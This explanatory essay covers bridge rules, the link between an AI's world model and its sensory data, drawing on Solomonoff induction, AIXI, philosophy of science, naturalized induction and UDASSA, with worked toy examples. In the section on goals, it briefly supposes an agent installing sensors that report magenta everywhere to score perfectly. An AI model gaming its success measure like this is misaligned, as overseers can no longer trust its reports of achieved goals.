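# Bridge rules: how an AI's model of the world connects to its sensory data, and why the connection can be uncertain

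## What a bridge rule is and where the problem comes from

A bridge rule connects a description of the physical world with the data that a reasoning system receives. Any system that explains its data by modelling the world relies on one, even if nobody wrote it down. In 2013, AI theorists began to study how a machine could find the right bridge rule, and what goes wrong when its designers fix the rule in advance. Philosophers of science had already worked on a closely related question for decades.

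Suppose a machine has a camera that produces a grid of numbers with each exposure, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The machine's hypotheses about its surroundings describe how many electrons and photons there are, where they are, and what laws govern their motion. The machine can't test even a true hypothesis of this kind on its own, because a list of particle positions doesn't by itself predict any number for the top left pixel. The machine also needs a statement such as "if this many photons strike this patch of silicon during the exposure, the top left number is 212". It can then use the particle theory to predict the number and compare the prediction with the number from the camera.

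*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) calls the gap a "type error", a programmer's term for trying to combine two incompatible kinds of data. The gap would remain even if the model used the same vocabulary as the input and contained colours instead of particles. A guess that some surface is cyan would still differ from a cyan entry in the machine's input, and something would have to link the two.

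An agent is any system that takes in data and chooses actions. In this literature, an observation, or sense datum, is an input, in the agent's own internal format, that causes the agent to update its beliefs. A physical hypothesis is a claim about what the world contains and how it changes, with no mention of what the agent perceives. A bridge rule links states of the modelled world to observations. If the agent gives the rule a probability and updates it on evidence, the rule is a bridge hypothesis. If the designers build the rule in with certainty, so that no evidence can change it, it is a bridge axiom. Suppose the camera machine has an axiom that pixel values always track the colour of the scene, and then the lens slowly yellows. The machine cannot attribute the change to the lens, so it has to conclude that the world is turning yellow.

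Bensinger argues against bridge axioms because they would give a machine more certainty than its designers have. Nobody is infinitely confident that present-day quantum field theory is the final account of how a sensor works, and a machine's hardware may change a good deal over its life. He imagines a very well-informed machine that has decoded its visual field into ones and zeros and has seen two voltage states in its own transistors under a microscope. It would still need a hypothesis about whether the positive voltage corresponds to the 1 or the 0.

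The word "phenomenology" in these posts can mislead, since it usually suggests consciousness. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges* it refers to an agent's models of its own internal data, and a footnote states that the post does not assume such reasoners are conscious. Data here means anything the agent compares with hypotheses and updates on. A reading of how much memory is in use counts as much as an image does, because it is evidence that the universe contains a computer with at least that much memory. Bensinger also brought in the "hard problem", the philosophical puzzle of why physical processes come with experience, and one reader complained that this was a distraction. The reader had a point, since the argument about bridge rules doesn't depend on the hard problem.

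In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) doubts that an agent could manage without a bridge, because data and hypotheses have different roles, with data causing the updates that hypotheses undergo. An agent with hypotheses but no data has only memories that never change. An agent with data but no hypotheses has a stream of images and no expectations. If it has both but no bridge, it collects images and never uses them. He allows one possible exception, updateless decision theory, a proposal in which the agent has no updatable hypotheses, but says he does not understand it well enough to judge.

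A commenter on the first post objected that the agent could write each hypothesis as a single program that outputs the agent's next input, with no separate bridge, and the predictions would be the same. That is correct, and the best-known formal theory of prediction works this way. But a program that predicts by simulating particles still needs some code to turn particles into pixel values, and that code is the bridge rule, now inside the program.

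### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff published that theory, Solomonoff induction, in 1964. In the version that Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, sets out, a predictor receives one bit at a time and has to give a probability for the next. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that write out bits. Each has a description length, the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed programming language, and a program of length n starts with weight 2^(−n). Every additional bit therefore halves the weight. Soares gives the reason as Occam's razor plus counting: long explanations outnumber short ones exponentially, so any particular long one has to get less. When a bit arrives, the predictor discards every program that did not write that bit in that place. Write ℓ(p) for the length of program p. After a string x, the probability that the next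 bit is 1 is

P(1 | x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) over programs whose output begins with x1 ÷ Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) over programs whose output begins with x

Suppose for simplicity that the language had only three programs, with made-up lengths. A 4-bit program writes zeros forever, a 5-bit program repeats 01 forever, and an 8-bit program writes 010101 and then ones forever. Their weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/256. The first bit is 0, which fits all three. The all-zeros program has 16/25 of the total weight, so the predictor gives a 36% probability that the second bit is 1. It is 1, which eliminates the all-zeros program. The other two write the same bits until the seventh, where the 5-bit program writes 0 and the 8-bit program writes 1. The 5-bit program has eight times the weight, so the odds are eight to one for 0.

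Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if any computable probability distribution generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) briefly explains why. The true source is one of the hypotheses in the sum and has positive weight, which limits how much worse the sum's predictions can be than the source's own. A prediction's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit. If the true source has weight 2^(−n), the predictor's total loss is at most n bits more than that of someone who knew the source from the start, however long the data run. In the toy case, with the alternating program as the source, the limit is five bits and the actual loss is about 1.6.

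The guarantee holds only if the source is computable. Sterkenburg calls this an inductive assumption like any other, general but still a restriction, and hard to evaluate because it amounts to a claim that nature is computable. Hilary Putnam found in 1963 that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Solomonoff's predictor is exempt from this result only because it is uncomputable, and any finite approximation to it loses the universal guarantee.

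Sterkenburg is also sceptical of the link with Occam's razor. The proof of convergence requires only that every computable source have some positive weight, not that shorter programs have more. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. The lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but for a given sequence, one can make that constant as large as one likes by choosing the language. He concludes that the theory gives little guidance to people who build learning systems, and that they would do better to examine the assumptions their methods already contain.

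Writers on bridge rules mostly use Solomonoff induction as an idealized model of a predictor with unlimited resources, so it matters little that nobody can run it. Its dependence on a language matters more, because one bridge rule can be forty bits simpler than another only relative to some language. The theorem also covers only the input bits. It doesn't settle whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one model of what produces them, a question called identifiability.

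Marcus Hutter extended the theory in 2000 from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, sends an action to its environment at each turn and gets back an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI weighs programs for the environment as Solomonoff induction does, and drops those that conflict with the history so far. In Soares's simplified description, it then looks a fixed number of turns ahead, calculates the expected reward of every sequence of actions, and performs the first action of the best sequence. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is uncomputable.

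*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) gives a small example of this kind of agent. The agent exchanges bits with another machine and assigns 25% probability to each of four hypotheses about it: it always returns 0, it always returns 1, it copies what it receives, or it inverts what it receives. The agent sends a 1 and gets a 1 back, which leaves "always 1" and "copies" at 50% each. If the agent's goal is to receive ones, it can now send ones forever, since both remaining hypotheses predict that it will get ones back. All four hypotheses are about which bit comes back, so none of them covers the case where the other machine rewrites the agent's memory or smashes the agent. Bensinger calls such agents Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. A Cartesian agent models itself as outside the world and in contact with it only through fixed input and output channels. The bridge rule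 of the agent in this example is a simple axiom that a 0 from the environment is a 0 in the input and a 1 is a 1.

### Correspondence rules and bridge laws

Philosophers of science recognized the need for a link between theory and data long before anyone raised it for machines. Carnap (1966), in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, starts from the theory of gases, whose laws concern the masses and velocities of molecules, while laboratory laws concern pressure and temperature. Nobody can deduce a laboratory law from the molecular laws alone, because the word "temperature" does not occur in them. Carnap therefore adds "correspondence rules" to connect the two. One rule makes the temperature on the thermometer proportional to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, and another pairs an electromagnetic oscillation of a certain frequency with a visible greenish-blue. He credits the same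 idea to Norman Campbell, who called the rules a "Dictionary", P. W. Bridgman, who called them operational rules, and Hans Reichenbach, who called them correlative definitions.

Carnap did not want to call correspondence rules definitions. A definition would settle the meaning of "electron" for good, whereas physicists keep adding rules. For decades in the nineteenth century, the basic laws of mechanics and electromagnetism hardly changed, while new measuring procedures kept bringing new correspondence rules. He warned that rules strong enough to define "electron" outright might even block progress. Bensinger made a similar case against bridge axioms almost fifty years later.

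The word "bridge" owes more to Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel. The university course notes *Theories in Science* summarise Hempel as dividing a theory into internal principles, which describe underlying entities such as atoms, and bridge principles, which relate those entities to phenomena that scientists already know. Without bridge principles, a theory would explain nothing and nobody could test it. Nagel wrote about reduction, which means deriving one theory from a more basic one. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook account, in which each concept F in the laws of the old theory needs a concept P in the new one that applies to exactly the same things, so that for all x, Fx if and only if Px. One can then derive the old laws from the new laws and these equivalences. Nagel's bridges connect one theory to another, so the camera machine's rule,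 which connects a model to sensory data, is closer to Carnap's and Hempel's.

Critics attacked the idea that observation and theory are separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) summarizes the main objections. If seeing through instruments doesn't count as observation, then neither does seeing through glasses, and Carnap himself conceded that there was no sharp line. N. R. Hanson went further, arguing that Tycho Brahe and Kepler literally saw different things at sunrise because they held different astronomical theories. For a machine, the problem of where to draw the line mostly goes away, because the input arrives at a definite register that an engineer can point to. Hanson's objection partly remains, because what the number 212 is evidence of still depends on the physics and the bridge rule together.

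Carnap's physicist, though, reads the thermometer from outside the gas. The camera machine can't observe the particles in its hypotheses from outside, because its lens, its memory and the processor that does the inference are all made of them.

### Naturalized induction

An agent that is a physical part of the world it reasons about is called an embedded agent. The problem of defining good inductive reasoning for such an agent is called naturalized induction. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) summarizes the task as finding a reasoning method that treats its own computations, inputs and conclusions as made of the same physical stuff as everything else in its model.

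The problem reached a wider audience in 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote about it on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger turned the material into five posts on the forum LessWrong between late 2013 and March 2014. The original Facebook posts are gone, but part of the discussion survives in the comments to *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. Several participants asked whether Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already solved the problem in a 2012 paper in which the environment can modify the agent. Yudkowsky thought they had not, because their agent still had its own tape and the paper contained no bridging laws. Joshua Fox replied, apparently correctly, that the separate tape was only there for purposes of discussion. Soares later raised an objection that is harder to answer. Orseau and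 Ring's formula requires a distribution that already describes one's beliefs about the environment, which is what a theory of induction is supposed to provide.

Nate Soares, also of the Berkeley institute, tried in his 2015 report to state the problem as exactly as Solomonoff had stated his. He acknowledged that he had not got that far, and offered three open questions instead.

Which environments should the agent have to cope with? For Solomonoff the answer was every computable one, but almost no program contains the agent as a part, and Soares reports that attempts to formalise what "contains" means here have been difficult. The set also has to include the real world. Physicists can apparently compute the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, to any finite precision, but the world once looked Newtonian too. A new theory may bring a new ontology, meaning the basic kinds of thing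 a model is built from, such as atoms, fields or qubits. (It may also force the agent to work out what its goals now refer to, a task known as ontology identification.)

Size makes this worse, because Solomonoff's predictor is larger than anything it predicts, while an embedded agent is smaller than its world. It does not help to limit the predictor to programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps between observations. Checking all of those programs takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that contains it must also run for more than t steps between observations. The predictor gives every such world a probability of zero. Realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent can consider, therefore fails from the start.

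Solomonoff's predictor is scored on a sequence of bits that it cannot influence, but an embedded agent can build a better sensor or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict. It is unclear whether either should count as better induction. The world can also act on the agent's internals, and the boundary between agent and world can shift over time. Soares mentions in passing that a physical environment need not contain anything that corresponds to "turns" or "observations", and the bridge problem is to find what does correspond to them.

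Soares expects the agent's prior to favour simple worlds, as Solomonoff's does, but simplicity is harder to define over "possible realities" than over programs that print bits. Bridge rules add another complication. In the toy world of *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a small grid of coloured tiles, two hypotheses fit the same data, but one has simpler physics and the other has a simpler bridge. A prior that counts the complexity of only the physics or only the bridge will therefore favour one hypothesis for the wrong reason.

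## How a physical hypothesis and a bridge hypothesis share the work of prediction

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes Cai, an agent in Bensinger's tile world that receives a series of coloured fields, each made of four patches that can be cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y). Cai has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY so far, and has to predict the fifth field. A footnote explains that when Bensinger says Cai believes something, this is shorthand for Cai weighing predictions and picking actions as though it had that belief.

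Cai first believes that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change state in steps according to fixed local laws. The grid is three tiles by three, every tile is white, black or grey, and Cai is the black tile in the middle. Tiles affect each other only across a shared edge, so Cai can sense only the four tiles next to it and has to infer what is in the corners. It guesses that the patches in each field show the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

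Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta, whichever direction they are in. The physics is more complicated. Grey and white tiles that touch exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile. (Without that last exception, Cai itself would turn white after the second field.)

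Hypothesis B keeps the rule about exchanging shades and drops everything else. Its bridge is more complicated, because a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The other colours work as in Hypothesis A.

When a grey tile touches two white ones, the exchange turns both white tiles grey, unless Hypothesis A's exception applies. The table shows the two hypotheses across five fields. The bottom row and Cai stay black throughout, and any tile not listed is white.

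| Field | Colours (south, west, north, east) | World on Hypothesis A | World on Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | CYYY | north-east grey | north-east grey |
| 3 | CYCM | east grey, north black | north and east grey |
| 4 | CYYY | north-east grey | north-west and north-east grey |
| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | east grey, north black | west, north and east grey |

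Both hypotheses begin with one grey tile, which moves into a corner where Cai can't see it. At the third field, Cai sees cyan to the north. Under Hypothesis A the northern tile has turned black, while under Hypothesis B it is grey and Cai misperceives it. The two worlds differ from then on, but Cai sees the same colours in both until the fifth field, when Hypothesis B's extra grey tile moves out of the north-west corner and Cai sees magenta to the west. From there, Cai's view alternates forever between CYYY and CYCM under Hypothesis A, and between CYYY and CMCM under Hypothesis B.

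### Weighing the two parts together

Bensinger says that complexity in the bridge trades off against complexity in the physics, but he gives no formula for the trade. The obvious candidate extends the weighting that Soares uses for programs, in which every additional bit halves the weight. Let W be a physical hypothesis and R a bridge rule. Then

P(W, R | data) ∝ P(data | W, R) × 2^(−[ℓ(W) + ℓ(R | W)])

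Here ℓ(W) is the number of bits needed to write down the physics, and ℓ(R | W) is the number needed to write down the bridge given the physics. Having the physics means the bridge takes fewer bits, because it can reuse terms the physics has defined. For example, Hypothesis B's bridge mentions grey tiles without having to explain what a grey tile is.

Both hypotheses give the first four fields a probability of 1, so only their lengths can distinguish them. Bensinger doesn't supply any lengths, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Hypothesis A needs 40 bits for its physics and 5 for its bridge, while Hypothesis B needs 25 and 17. The totals are 45 and 42, and the three-bit difference makes the odds 8 to 1 for Hypothesis B. But someone might think a bit in the bridge should count for more than a bit in the physics, or for less.

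| Weight of one bridge bit | Total for A | Total for B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 32,768 to 1 for B |
| 1 | 45 | 42 | 8 to 1 for B |
| 1.25 | 46.25 | 46.25 | even |
| 2 | 50 | 59 | 512 to 1 for A |

The data are the same in every row, but the preference for Hypothesis B disappears if bridge bits count for a quarter more than physics bits, and Cai should be nearly certain of Hypothesis A if bridge bits count double.

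How much the weighting of bridge bits matters depends on the data that follow. If Cai's senses are perfect, the fifth field eliminates one of the hypotheses whatever the prior odds were. Suppose instead that one patch in ten shows a wrong colour, with both wrong colours equally likely, and that Hypothesis B is true. A magenta patch in the west then has a probability of 0.9 on Hypothesis B and 0.05 on Hypothesis A, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 18 in favour of B. If Cai counts all bits equally, it favours B by 144 to 1 after the fifth field. If it counts bridge bits double, it still favours A by 28 to 1. Because the hypotheses disagree only on every other field, it doesn't favour B until the ninth, when the odds reach about 11 to 1. The bad weighting gives Cai four extra fields of wrong beliefs, which is tolerable, but it would never recover if no data could separate the hypotheses.

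A decent argument for counting all bits equally is that people can draw the line between physics and bridge in different places. Hypothesis B puts the odd behaviour of northern greys in the bridge. A very similar hypothesis could put it in the physics, by placing a sheet of coloured glass between Cai and the northern tile. If all bits have the same weight, it makes little difference which description Cai uses. If physics bits and bridge bits had different weights, Cai could make a hypothesis more probable just by relabelling part of it.

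Counting physical and bridge bits equally has an awkward consequence, though. In the fourteenth episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a formal theory of naturalized induction, points out that physicists apply Occam's razor to short, elegant theories such as quantum field theory, but the translation from quantum fields to what a camera will record is "something monstrous". If so, most of the bits in a realistic hypothesis belong to the bridge, and the bridge's length can determine which physical hypothesis is favored. Kosoy gives the example of a rival hypothesis in which the AI is inside a simulation, and the simulators write its inputs somewhere that is easy to describe. If that saved a hundred bits, the simulation hypothesis would gain a factor of 2^100 in prior probability without any better evidence.

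Part of a bridge hypothesis's length specifies where the observer is in the world. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, therefore calls a theory complete only when it combines an objective account of the universe with a process that describes the observer. In Cai's world, the description of the observer's location is very short because there are only nine tiles to choose from.

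So there is no agreed way to weigh the complexity of a physical hypothesis against that of a bridge hypothesis. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger admits that designers might penalize one kind too much relative to the other, and he offers no way to check. A hypothesis's length also depends on the programming language, as Sterkenburg stressed, and a change of language can reverse a gap as small as three bits.

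### Bridges that are too rich or too poor

Bensinger warns against ignoring the bits needed to specify a bridge hypothesis when measuring complexity. His example is a universe that consists of a single apricot, in which each atom has its own bridge to some complex experience. The physics is about as simple as it could be, but the bridge hypothesis makes all the predictions by listing the data.

Judging hypotheses by description length favours the apricot at first. There are three possible colours, so a list needs about 1.6 bits for each patch and 6.3 for each field, or about 25 bits for Cai's first four fields. Even Hypothesis B needs 42. If we suppose that the apricot itself takes no bits to describe, these invented numbers put it ahead by roughly 100,000 to 1. But it doesn't help Cai to predict anything, because there are 81 possible fifth fields and the list is equally long whichever one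 it ends in. The list also grows with each new field, while Hypothesis B stays at 42 bits. If B's predictions keep coming true, it is ahead by about five to one after seven fields.

A lower weight on bridge bits postpones this. At half weight, the apricot hypothesis stays ahead until the eleventh field, and at zero weight it stays ahead forever. It eventually falls behind at any positive weight, so the example rules out zero weight but gives little guidance on which positive weight is right.

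A commenter on Bensinger's post made a related point. With a strange enough encoding, one can read any agent's experiences off the atoms of a rock, so an agent might conclude that it is the rock. But an encoding tailored to past experiences will predict the next few incorrectly. An agent that learns from its errors will then have to give up the hypothesis that it is the rock, unless it keeps switching to ever more complicated encodings.

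Bridges can also be too simple. If designers penalize complexity in the bridge very heavily, the agent will favour a rule such as "a thing exists if and only if I experience it", and conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own perceptions. Cai would believe in a world that contains coloured patches in rows of four and no corner tiles.

Whether this would work for Cai depends on which hypothesis is true. On Hypothesis A, CYYM is always followed by CYYY, CYYY by CYCM, and CYCM by CYYY, so a law about visible patches works. On Hypothesis B, such a law fails because the second and fourth fields are both CYYY, but CYCM follows one and CMCM follows the other. The two states differ in the north-west corner, where Cai can't see the difference. If the world contains only what Cai perceives, no law that uses the present state alone can predict both of the fields that follow.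 Cai could add a memory of earlier fields to its laws, but that would reconstruct the hidden tile in a clumsier form.

### What else a bridge can connect

The bridges so far run from a tile outside Cai to a colour inside it. Bensinger's definition also includes bridges that run the other way, from a decision the agent registers to the movement that follows, or to the result it expects from the movement. An agent with a wrong bridge for its actions will misjudge what it can do, even if its physical hypothesis and eyesight are perfect.

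The cause of an experience may also lie inside the agent, as with the reading of memory use. Such internal data can be evidence about the wider world. Bensinger gives the example of a person who longs to have children and could infer from that longing alone that they may be an evolved creature in a universe where evolution happens. Scientists tend to distrust such evidence because people are not very good at observing their own minds, but a machine with reliable internal monitors might have less reason to distrust it.

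Some bridges don't involve cause and effect. A bridge hypothesis can be that a certain perception is identical to a certain physical state, or only that the two occur together, for whatever reason. A bridge can also link one sense to another. "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate" links vision to taste without specifying how either relates to molecules.

The bridge to the agent's own hardware is harder. Cai can't be just one black tile, as it believes, because a tile with three possible states is far too simple to carry out Cai's reasoning. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid, or the grid has much more detail than Cai thinks. Bensinger later redraws the world as a nine-by-nine grid, with Cai as the central block of nine tiles and finer patterns underneath that perform its computations. In one version, Cai has a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, so it needs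 one bridge hypothesis linking its perceptions to the left side and another linking its decisions to the right. With these, it can work out that damage to its left side would make its beliefs less accurate, without anyone having told it to protect its sensor.

Hardware bridges have to cover some unusual cases. After a modification, Cai might perceive its surroundings as smells instead of colours, which a hypothesis that only outputs cyan, magenta and yellow can't express. A complete bridge also has to specify which physical states produce no data, such as those in which Cai is unconscious or destroyed. Cai can't update after its own death, so it has to get this part right beforehand. It also can't solve the problem by containing a perfect model of itself, because that model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end.

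### Whether the division is arbitrary

All this assumes that a hypothesis has two parts. The commenter who wanted to write each hypothesis as a single program thought people make this assumption out of habit. In the commenter's view, the real hypothesis is the behaviour of the whole program, and people picture an outside world plus a link to the senses because human brains happen to be good at thinking that way.

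*Mind before matter* (2018) develops a more radical version, which starts from an observer's states and does not assume a physical world. Algorithmic probability, the kind of weighting that Solomonoff used, governs how one state follows another. The paper derives that, after many states, the observer's experience will look like the output of some simple computation. The rest of the computation then acts as an external world, which the paper calls a "convenient fiction" for predicting what comes next. Although the theory denies that the world is fundamental, it still has an output and a remainder for a bridge to connect.

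Kosoy's conversation with Filan gives a reason to think the division matters, because it can change which hypotheses count as simple. If somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black, the AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes when all the pixels are black. If the hypothesis is a single program that predicts the pixels, this change adds almost nothing to its length, because "all pixels are black" is a very short condition on the input. A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, because the laws of nature don't refer to this camera, and describing it in terms of particles would take an enormous number of bits.

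Separating the physical hypothesis from the bridge hypothesis helps, because the physical hypothesis isn't allowed to mention what the agent perceives. The strange law then has to identify the camera in physical terms, which takes a longer description. But the separation doesn't fully solve the problem. An unrestricted bridge could leave the physics alone and specify that, after an all-black image, the agent's inputs come from a copy of the same physics with one constant altered. This adds little to the description once the physics has been written down. To exclude it, a designer would have to limit what bridges are allowed to compute, and it isn't obvious how to do this without also excluding true bridges, which may be very complicated.

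The division is more useful when something changes. Suppose the fault in Hypothesis B lies in Cai's northern sensor, and someone replaces the sensor just before the fifth field. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile really is black, so Cai should still expect CYCM. Under Hypothesis B, Cai should now see the northern tile as grey and expect CMMM. Cai can work out the second prediction by deleting one clause from the bridge hypothesis and leaving the physical hypothesis unchanged. If its hypothesis were a single program that printed the right colours without separating physics from bridge, Cai wouldn't know which lines to change.

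A defender of the single program could answer that a good program would simulate the sensor along with everything else, so replacing the sensor would be one more event in the world. This is a fair answer, and a capable machine should work this way. It shortens the bridge, which now starts at the register where the input arrives instead of at the tile. The remaining bridge can still fail if someone changes the register or moves the agent to a new computer. Bensinger concedes that explicit bridges don't guarantee success in such cases either. A scheme that suits one kind of brain may fail to predict what perception will be like after the visual system expands onto new hardware. He also thinks it risky to fix a permanent line between the two kinds of hypothesis.

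Goals give the agent another reason to keep track of the division between its physical and bridge hypotheses. At one point, Bensinger has Cai try to turn as many tiles grey as possible. At the fourth field, the world contains one grey tile under Hypothesis A and two under Hypothesis B, but Cai sees no magenta under either hypothesis. To count its successes, Cai has to find the part of its hypothesis that stands for tiles. If it counts magenta patches instead, it could get a perfect score by installing sensors that report magenta for everything.

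## The cost of saying where in the world the data arise

Cai could be on any of nine tiles, so specifying its location takes just over three bits. A machine in a universe like ours has to pick out one camera among everything that exists, and the laws of physics don't determine which one. Two cameras on opposite sides of a street obey the same laws but record different images, so even a perfect physical theory can't predict the machine's data without the added information of which camera they come from.

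Hutter uses an extreme case to show what happens if we don't count this addition. The whole numbers written in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), form a sequence that begins 11011100101 and contains every finite string of zeros and ones. If the history of our universe can be coded as a very long string, like a video file, the sequence contains that string, along with histories in which the Moon explodes tomorrow. A program of a few lines can write out the sequence. If the best theory were the shortest program whose output contains our data, this program would count as a better theory than any in physics.

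But it predicts nothing, because any record of past data occurs in the sequence infinitely often, followed equally often by a 0 and by a 1. To get a prediction, we have to specify which occurrence is ours. For a typical string of n bits, writing down the position of even the first occurrence takes about n bits, as many as the data itself.

Hutter's complete theories are therefore pairs of programs. One, q, writes out a universe. The other, s, is a bridge rule that contains the observer's location and uses it, along with the observer's orientation and powers of perception, to extract the observer's data from that universe. Among the pairs that reproduce all the data so far, Hutter picks the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

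### How long the address is

Hutter estimates that it takes about 111 bits to give an observer's address in the world. On his rough count, 3 × 10^22 stars have existed, so giving the Sun's place in a list of stars ordered by when they formed takes 75 bits. Choosing Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and choosing one person among seven billion takes 33. He guesses that a program for the Standard Model plus gravity would fill ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. The address would add less than one per cent to that.

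But a program that uses the list also needs code to recognise stars, planets and people in a raw table of particles or fields, and this code belongs to s. The program could use plain coordinates instead. Picking one of 10^80 places, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, takes log₂(10^80) ≈ 266 bits. Picking one second out of 14 billion years takes another 59. The read-out rule adds to these 325 bits, because it has to specify which voltages to read at that place, in what order, and which of them count as a 1.

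Nobody knows how long a read-out rule for a real camera or brain would be. In the post *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy judges that the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics, though far fewer than the full state of the universe. If that is right, Hutter's 111 bits are the smaller part of s.

The address rarely determines the choice between physical theories, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. Making the universe a thousand times larger adds about ten bits to the address. Modern cosmology puts us at an unremarkable spot in an enormous world, and Hutter defends it on the grounds that its better predictions far outweigh the extra bits.

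The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics looks like an exception. In this interpretation, the world splits at every quantum event, so the address must also include the observer's branch. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, worried that this would make the address so long that a many-worlds universe could explain almost nobody's data. He thought one possible solution was that many-worlds is false and a short program generates quantum randomness, but he didn't find this attractive.

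The difficulty shrinks if one adds up the weights of all the programs that produce the same data. Suppose a thousand two-way splits make no difference to what the observer perceives. Specifying one exact branch then takes a thousand extra bits, which divides its program's weight by 2^1000, but 2^1000 branches contain the same data, so their total weight is unchanged. Splits that do affect the data still take one bit each. A theory with genuine chance needs the same number of bits for them, because it gives each outcome a probability of one half.

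### Weighing observers by their addresses

In the late 1990s Wei Dai suggested using program lengths to work out which observer one is likely to be. He did so on the Everything List, a mailing list about theories in which all possible worlds exist. Hal Finney, another member, explained the idea in *Summary of UDASSA*. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano, later known for his work on AI alignment, seems to have reinvented the idea in 2011.

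The name stands for "universal distribution", which is Solomonoff's weighting, plus "absolute self-selection assumption". An observer-moment is a piece of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Its weight is the combined weight of all the programs that output a description of it, and people should expect to find themselves in an observer-moment in proportion to that weight. Finney suspected that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts, one that makes a universe and one that finds the observer in it and outputs the description. In a later message, *Re: MGA 1*, Finney (2008) estimated that such a program would be tens of thousands of bits long, compared with billions for the raw neural data. A program that read the experience off a rock would again have to contain the whole pattern, so rocks contribute practically nothing to the moment's weight.

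Nobody has proved that the shortest programs divide into one part that describes the world and another that locates the data in it. A well-compressed program might use the same code for both, and then there would be no separate address to measure.

In Finney's version, each exact copy adds weight. If a scientist copies a simulated person, one program can point to the original and another of about the same length can point to the copy, so the experience has twice the weight. But this assumes that the rule locates people by coordinates. The shortest rule might instead locate the scientist's laboratory and then use a number to specify which copy to read. With 64 copies, the number takes six bits, which reduces each copy's weight to 1/64, so all 64 together have no more weight than a single person would.

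Identical copies can also have unequal weights. Suppose a million copies wake up in numbered rooms, and the rule identifies each copy by its room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 1,000,000 takes twenty, so the copy in room 1 has about 500,000 times the weight. Unequal weights are useful in an infinite world, because infinitely many copies can't all have the same positive probability, but shrinking weights can add up to one. Still, it is hard to believe that you are more likely to be in a room because its number is short.

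Suppose there are only rooms 1 and 2. The second number is one digit longer, so the odds are two to one for room 1. If each copy is offered a bet that wins $40 in room 1 and loses $60 in room 2, each expects to gain nearly $7 and accepts, but together they lose $20.

The size of the hardware also matters. Christiano imagined a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulated person and then splits into two computers, each one atom thick. It would be strange if the split created a second person at some precise moment. On UDASSA the split changes nothing, because a program could already point to either layer. Finney, in *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience*, credits Dai with the underlying point that observer-moments on large computers have more weight. An address for a computer that fills 1,024 of the 10^80 places needs only 256 bits instead of 266, since any of those places will do.

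The same reasoning applies to time. Finney noticed that a lasting recording of brain activity might outweigh the brain, because the program can specify the recording's time less precisely. A recording that survives for a thousand years would need about 35 fewer bits to locate than an experience that lasts one second, which gives it about 30 billion times the weight. Finney accepted this, and also concluded that we should be surprised to find ourselves as miniaturised or speeded-up minds, unless there were a great many of them.

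Dai asked whether a person living on the thick computer would be indifferent between moving to a thin one and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation gets shut down. Both options halve the person's weight, but most people would surely prefer to move. A defender can reply that the shortest rule may follow the computation rather than the atoms, which would make thickness irrelevant. But then the theory's answer depends on which rule is shortest. Nobody can work that out, and in practice people tend to pick a rule that gives the answer they already wanted.

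### Why Dai gave it up

Dai had abandoned UDASSA by September 2007, and he later reposted his reasons in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In his main example, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it shows 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you. You then guess whether it showed 0, and if you are right, he supports your family. Counting one universe for each result, 91 of the 100 copies are in the universe with the 0, so you should be 91% confident that the die showed 0. But Dai would answer "no", because that helps his family in nine universes out of ten. He concluded that what matters is the weight of the outcomes he cares about, not the weight of his own observer-moment.

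A commenter on the repost gave a defense of the 91% that seems right. The family gets paid once per universe, no matter how many copies guess correctly, so someone can believe that the die probably shows 0 and still have good reason to say "no".

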